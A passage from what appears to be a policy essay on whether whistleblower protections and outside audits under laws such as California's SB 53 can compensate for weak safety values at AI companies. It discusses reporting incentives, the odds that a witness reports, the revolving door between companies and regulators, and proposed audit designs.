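Other evidence suggests that crowding out is far from inevitable. When Burbano and Chiles warned online workers about checks, the workers cheated less on the whole, although adding messages about the employer's values made little further difference. Codes also seem to work better when organisations enforce them. A 2023 review by Wallmeier, cited by Beri and Baker, found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but that experiments conflict on whether rewards crowd out moral motives. Beri and Baker also describe a study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical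 industry, all of whom had filed lawsuits that could pay them a share of the money recovered. The whistleblowers' three main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. The chance of a reward had evidently not removed these motives, though the study could not include anyone the money had discouraged from filing.

### One honest witness

Without outside rules, a company needs nearly everyone with the power to do serious harm to behave well. Protected reporting relies less on values, because one person who knows about a breach and is willing to report it may be enough. Suppose five people know about a false safety report and each independently has a 5% chance of telling a regulator. The chance that at least one does is about 23%. If protection raises each person's chance to 20%, the overall chance rises to about 67%. The overall chance will be lower if each person waits for someone else to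 go first.

Reporting is much less useful against a concealed member who works alone. If a tester signs off a test that never took place, there may be no witness, and only an audit is likely to catch the false sign-off. A company with poor values can also limit the number of witnesses by telling fewer people about its decisions.

Outside bodies need honest and capable people too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law under which companies design their own safety practices and the government can check their claims. The experts who understand these practices move between companies and government. Since working on the paper, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and an office without such experts could not judge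 a company's evidence. Regulators don't lose a bonus when a launch is late, as company employees might, but an official who hopes to work for a company later still has a reason to go easy on it.

### Testing the rules

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymized figures each year on the whistleblower reports that the office has reviewed. These figures will be hard to interpret alone, because a rise from five reports to 20 could mean that misconduct had increased or that employees had become less afraid to report it.

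From 2028, the Illinois audits could help separate these explanations. Auditors could check whether an employee had already reported each serious breach they found. If employees had reported five out of 20, the reporting rate would be 25%, and researchers could see whether it rose as protection improved. Researchers would need several years of data and an agreement between the states to share confidential reports, because few companies are large enough for these laws to cover.

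To learn whether rules work without good values, researchers could rate the decisions each company made before the audits began. If breaches then fell as much at companies with poor records as at those with good ones, outside rules would be making up for weak values. If breaches fell only at companies with good records, the rules would depend on good values to work.

The same audits could test for crowding out. Auditors could announce which safety work they would examine and secretly check a sample of the rest. If staff became more careful with the announced work and less careful with everything else, the penalties would probably be weakening staff members' own reasons to be honest, or at least drawing attention away from work that nobody seemed to be checking.
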